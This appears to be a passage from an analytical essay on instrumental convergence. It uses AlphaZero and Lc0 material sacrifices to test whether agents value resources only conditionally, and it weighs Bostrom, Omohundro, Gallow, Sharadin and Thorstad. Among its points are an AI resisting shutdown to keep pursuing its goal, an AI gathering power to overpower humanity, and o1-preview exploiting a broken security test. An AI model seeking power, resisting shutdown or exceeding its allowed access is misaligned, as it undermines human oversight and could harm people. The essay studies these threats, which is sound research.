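| Evidence | What it shows about conditional valuation | Would the agent with a weak preference look the same? |
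|---|---|---|
| Stockfish matches | AlphaZero stays behind in material for dozens of moves when it expects a better result | Yes. The published games do not reveal how small a gain is enough for a sacrifice |
| Piece values in training | A preference for material develops from results alone, and later allows for compensation | Yes. A small bonus in proportion to the usual piece values would hardly change their ratios |
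| Altered rules | AlphaZero's trades follow what the pieces are worth under each set of rules | Mostly, but it would not capture its own queen for no reason |
| Won endgames | Lc0 stops protecting pieces that it no longer needs | No. It would keep the knight and promote to a queen |
| Odds games | An engine can win from far behind against opponents who make mistakes | Yes. It would also have to play on without the missing piece |

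Won endgames are the most sensitive test because the choice of move barely changes AlphaZero's chances of winning. A bonus of 0.001 per point of material would make a knight worth 0.003, six times the difference of 0.0005 in the invented example. In the games against Stockfish, the same bonus would be too small to notice among much larger changes in AlphaZero's chances.

This evidence is limited because Brausch picked the game as a fine example and Lc0 is a different program from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's needless captures of its own queens support the same conclusion, but they come from very fast games. The evidence also wouldn't reveal a preference smaller than the errors in an engine's estimates.

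Even a weak preference for resources is worth ruling out. It makes little difference while an agent is still working towards its main objective, but once the objective is nearly achieved, it could determine everything the agent does, much as the moves-left output determines which winning move Lc0 plays. AlphaZero's training formula includes no secondary preference of this kind. A habit of keeping material could have had the same effect, but AlphaZero shows little sign of one in won positions.

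### Whether the behaviour stays inside the game

In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one contributor argued that a chess program need not show instrumental convergence, because a program that searches only among chess moves will never find a plan to resist being switched off or to get more computing power. Gram Stone replied that defenders of the thesis would expect convergence within chess, where a program will often take steps that help with many chess plans. Gram Stone added that dangerous programs would differ because they model the natural world instead of chess.

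The reply was that Bostrom describes a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and he would presumably predict the same of a chess program, whatever concepts it uses. Also, instrumental convergence would hardly be an interesting problem if it were so easy to confine to a game.

AlphaZero supports the first part of Gram Stone's view. Winning material helps with many different plans in chess, and AlphaZero learned to value it early. Its behaviour can't show why this preference stayed within the game, because AlphaZero couldn't act outside the game.

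*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the same forum, takes this confinement as a sign that chess programs aren't really trying to win. They don't protest when an opponent makes an illegal move, and they don't look for more games. The post argues that many possible goals look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, and that training on chess gives no reason to expect a program to learn the goal that would also apply in the real world.

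A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, answered that chess programs do pursue a goal, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all and check that none is dangerous. Nobody could do this for a system that can write any text or run any program. The post's author replied that how narrowly a system is trained matters more than how many outputs it has, and that a language model trained to play chess would get better at it without coming to want to win.

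Both explanations fit AlphaZero, which had narrow training and few possible outputs. They would lead to different predictions about a general system that learned chess and could also control a computer. Under either explanation, AlphaZero's failure to seek computing power is not evidence against Omohundro's argument, because no chess move could have gained it any.

The same is true of shutdown. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off if that would mean playing no chess. AlphaZero cannot consider this possibility. Its objective also differs from that of Omohundro's robot, which wants as many wins as possible and so can always use more resources to play another game. AlphaZero's training scored each game separately, and being switched off between games would not lower any score. A version of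 AlphaZero that understood the world but cared only about the game in progress would therefore still have less reason than the robot to protect itself.

Chess also differs from the world in how resources can grow. A player starts with sixteen pieces and pawns and can't add to that number, though a pawn can promote to a stronger piece. Outside chess, resources can produce more resources, as Bostrom's self-copying probes do, which makes gathering them early much more valuable. AlphaZero never had to decide whether to invest in resources that multiply, so its readiness to give up a pawn may be weak evidence of how a similar agent would treat such an investment.

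Chess is also zero-sum, so AlphaZero had nothing to gain from leaving its opponent with anything useful. People and AI systems can both gain from trade, so an agent with AlphaZero's attitude to resources might be less hostile outside chess. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that this lasts only until the agent is strong enough to get more by force than by trade.

### Drives that come from evolution

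One objection to the acquisition thesis is that people want wealth and power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas AI systems have no such ancestors and so should not want these things.

Bostrom accepts that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury or rivals, though he expects even an alien to have motives concerning them if it evolved. He also attributes much of the wealth people accumulate to social motives such as status. But his argument requires only an agent that has a goal and can tell what would help it reach that goal, whether or not the agent inherited any motives.

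AlphaZero came to value material without any evolved drives, and it sacrifices material when doing so helps it win. Human players have evolved drives, and they also give up queens when doing so helps them win. An agent therefore does not need an evolved drive to value a resource, and having one does not prevent it from giving the resource up.

A critic can still distinguish valuing a resource within a task from wanting to dominate others. AlphaZero shows how such valuing can develop without evolution, but not how a desire to dominate can. The critic might add that people value some resources far beyond their usefulness, which AlphaZero seems not to do.

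An AI that did not evolve also lacks restraints that people have. The concern for others that helps keep most people from robbing banks probably has evolutionary roots too. AlphaZero took whatever helped it win, with no concern for its opponent, which does no harm in chess.

### Doubts about the general thesis

Gallow, Sharadin and Thorstad accept that resources are often useful. They doubt that this is enough to predict what a superintelligent agent would do.

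Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what is useful to have from what an agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow values the time it would take to earn it more than the money. Some people reply that gathering resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about what the agent wants.

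To avoid such assumptions, Gallow treats the agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks what the agent would probably choose. Whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Gallow finds that, on average, the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. It has no general lean towards gathering resources. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has a good reason not to gather resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

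The milk example closely resembles a gambit, where a player gives up a pawn because going after it would take too long. But DeepMind chose AlphaZero's objective rather than drawing it at random, and network after network trained on it learned to value material. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want that task done, but he sets the point aside. If AI companies mostly train systems for large, open-ended tasks, resources may help with nearly all of those tasks, whatever is true of random desires. Companies could also choose objectives that are more like delivering milk, which is some reassurance.

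Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The usual answer is that it makes success more likely, but philosophers have had great trouble saying more likely than what. Sharadin's solution is always to compare one action with another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

Gathering extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than gathering none. Sharadin argues that this isn't alarming, because an agent will rarely have only those two options. It would be alarming if extreme amounts also served almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but for many goals they don't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

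Chess players routinely compare how much the same material is worth in different positions. An extra knight helps a great deal when the position is level but hardly any when it is already won. Keeping a pawn can even lower the chance of winning if giving it up would have made the player's other pieces more active.

Bostrom's paperclip example is a possible reply. The buyer with a million dollars could pay someone to make sure that the shop is open and the gum is real, so the chances are not exactly equal. Sharadin thinks that such reasons, if they exist at all, are probably very weak. Bostrom's argument can work with very weak reasons, as long as the agent has no stronger reason to do something else. They disagree about how often an agent would have a stronger reason.

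Thorstad criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, arguing that it is true but not new that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. Thorstad gives the example of caring little for coffee beans and grinding them every morning. How much the agent cares about each region is an input to the model, and the agent's designers would presumably set it. They could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

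Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly anticipate this. In their universe of bits, an agent that gives a region a high weight still turns as many of its bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest for energy, until at most one 0 remains. If the inhabitants liked their particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it, so a high weight protects them only if the agent also values what they value.

One of Thorstad's other remedies is to have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. As an invented example, suppose that seizing a region's resources is worth 1,000 to the agent and has a γ of 0.01, while a modest plan is worth 50 and has a γ of 0.99. The agent would choose the modest plan, which scores 49.5, over the seizure, which scores 10. Thorstad also finds it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower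 humanity but too simple to follow a rule like this.

The difficulty is getting the agent to learn the rule. In the model, designers write the utility function directly, but modern systems learn from training, and what they learn can differ from the formula. The caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in Lc0's network is an example. Training with a term that penalises catastrophic actions could likewise produce habits that only partly match it. This is a reason to test such remedies, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

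### Testing for surplus acquisition in trained agents

Language models can act outside a game, so experiments on them can address questions that AlphaZero's games leave open. In a 2026 experiment by Alparslan and colleagues, rewarding a model for correct answers did not steadily strengthen its reasoning about things like evading shutdown. This gives some indirect evidence about resource acquisition, but what a model writes about acquiring resources may not match what it does.

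o1-preview's action during the broken security test is an example of conditional acquisition, because the model had not yet finished its task. It doesn't show whether the model would have taken more than it needed.

An experimenter could test why an agent acquires more of a resource than it needs by giving it a task that requires a known amount, such as ten units of computing time, and letting it request as much as it likes. The experimenter would vary the penalty for each extra unit and how sure the agent can be that it has succeeded. An agent like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example should request more when it is unsure of success, and less as the penalty rises. An agent that resembles Lc0 in a won endgame would sometimes take unneeded units and sometimes leave them when there was no penalty, but even a very small penalty should stop it from taking them. An agent that valued the resource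 for its own sake would keep taking units until the penalty exceeded what another unit was worth to it.
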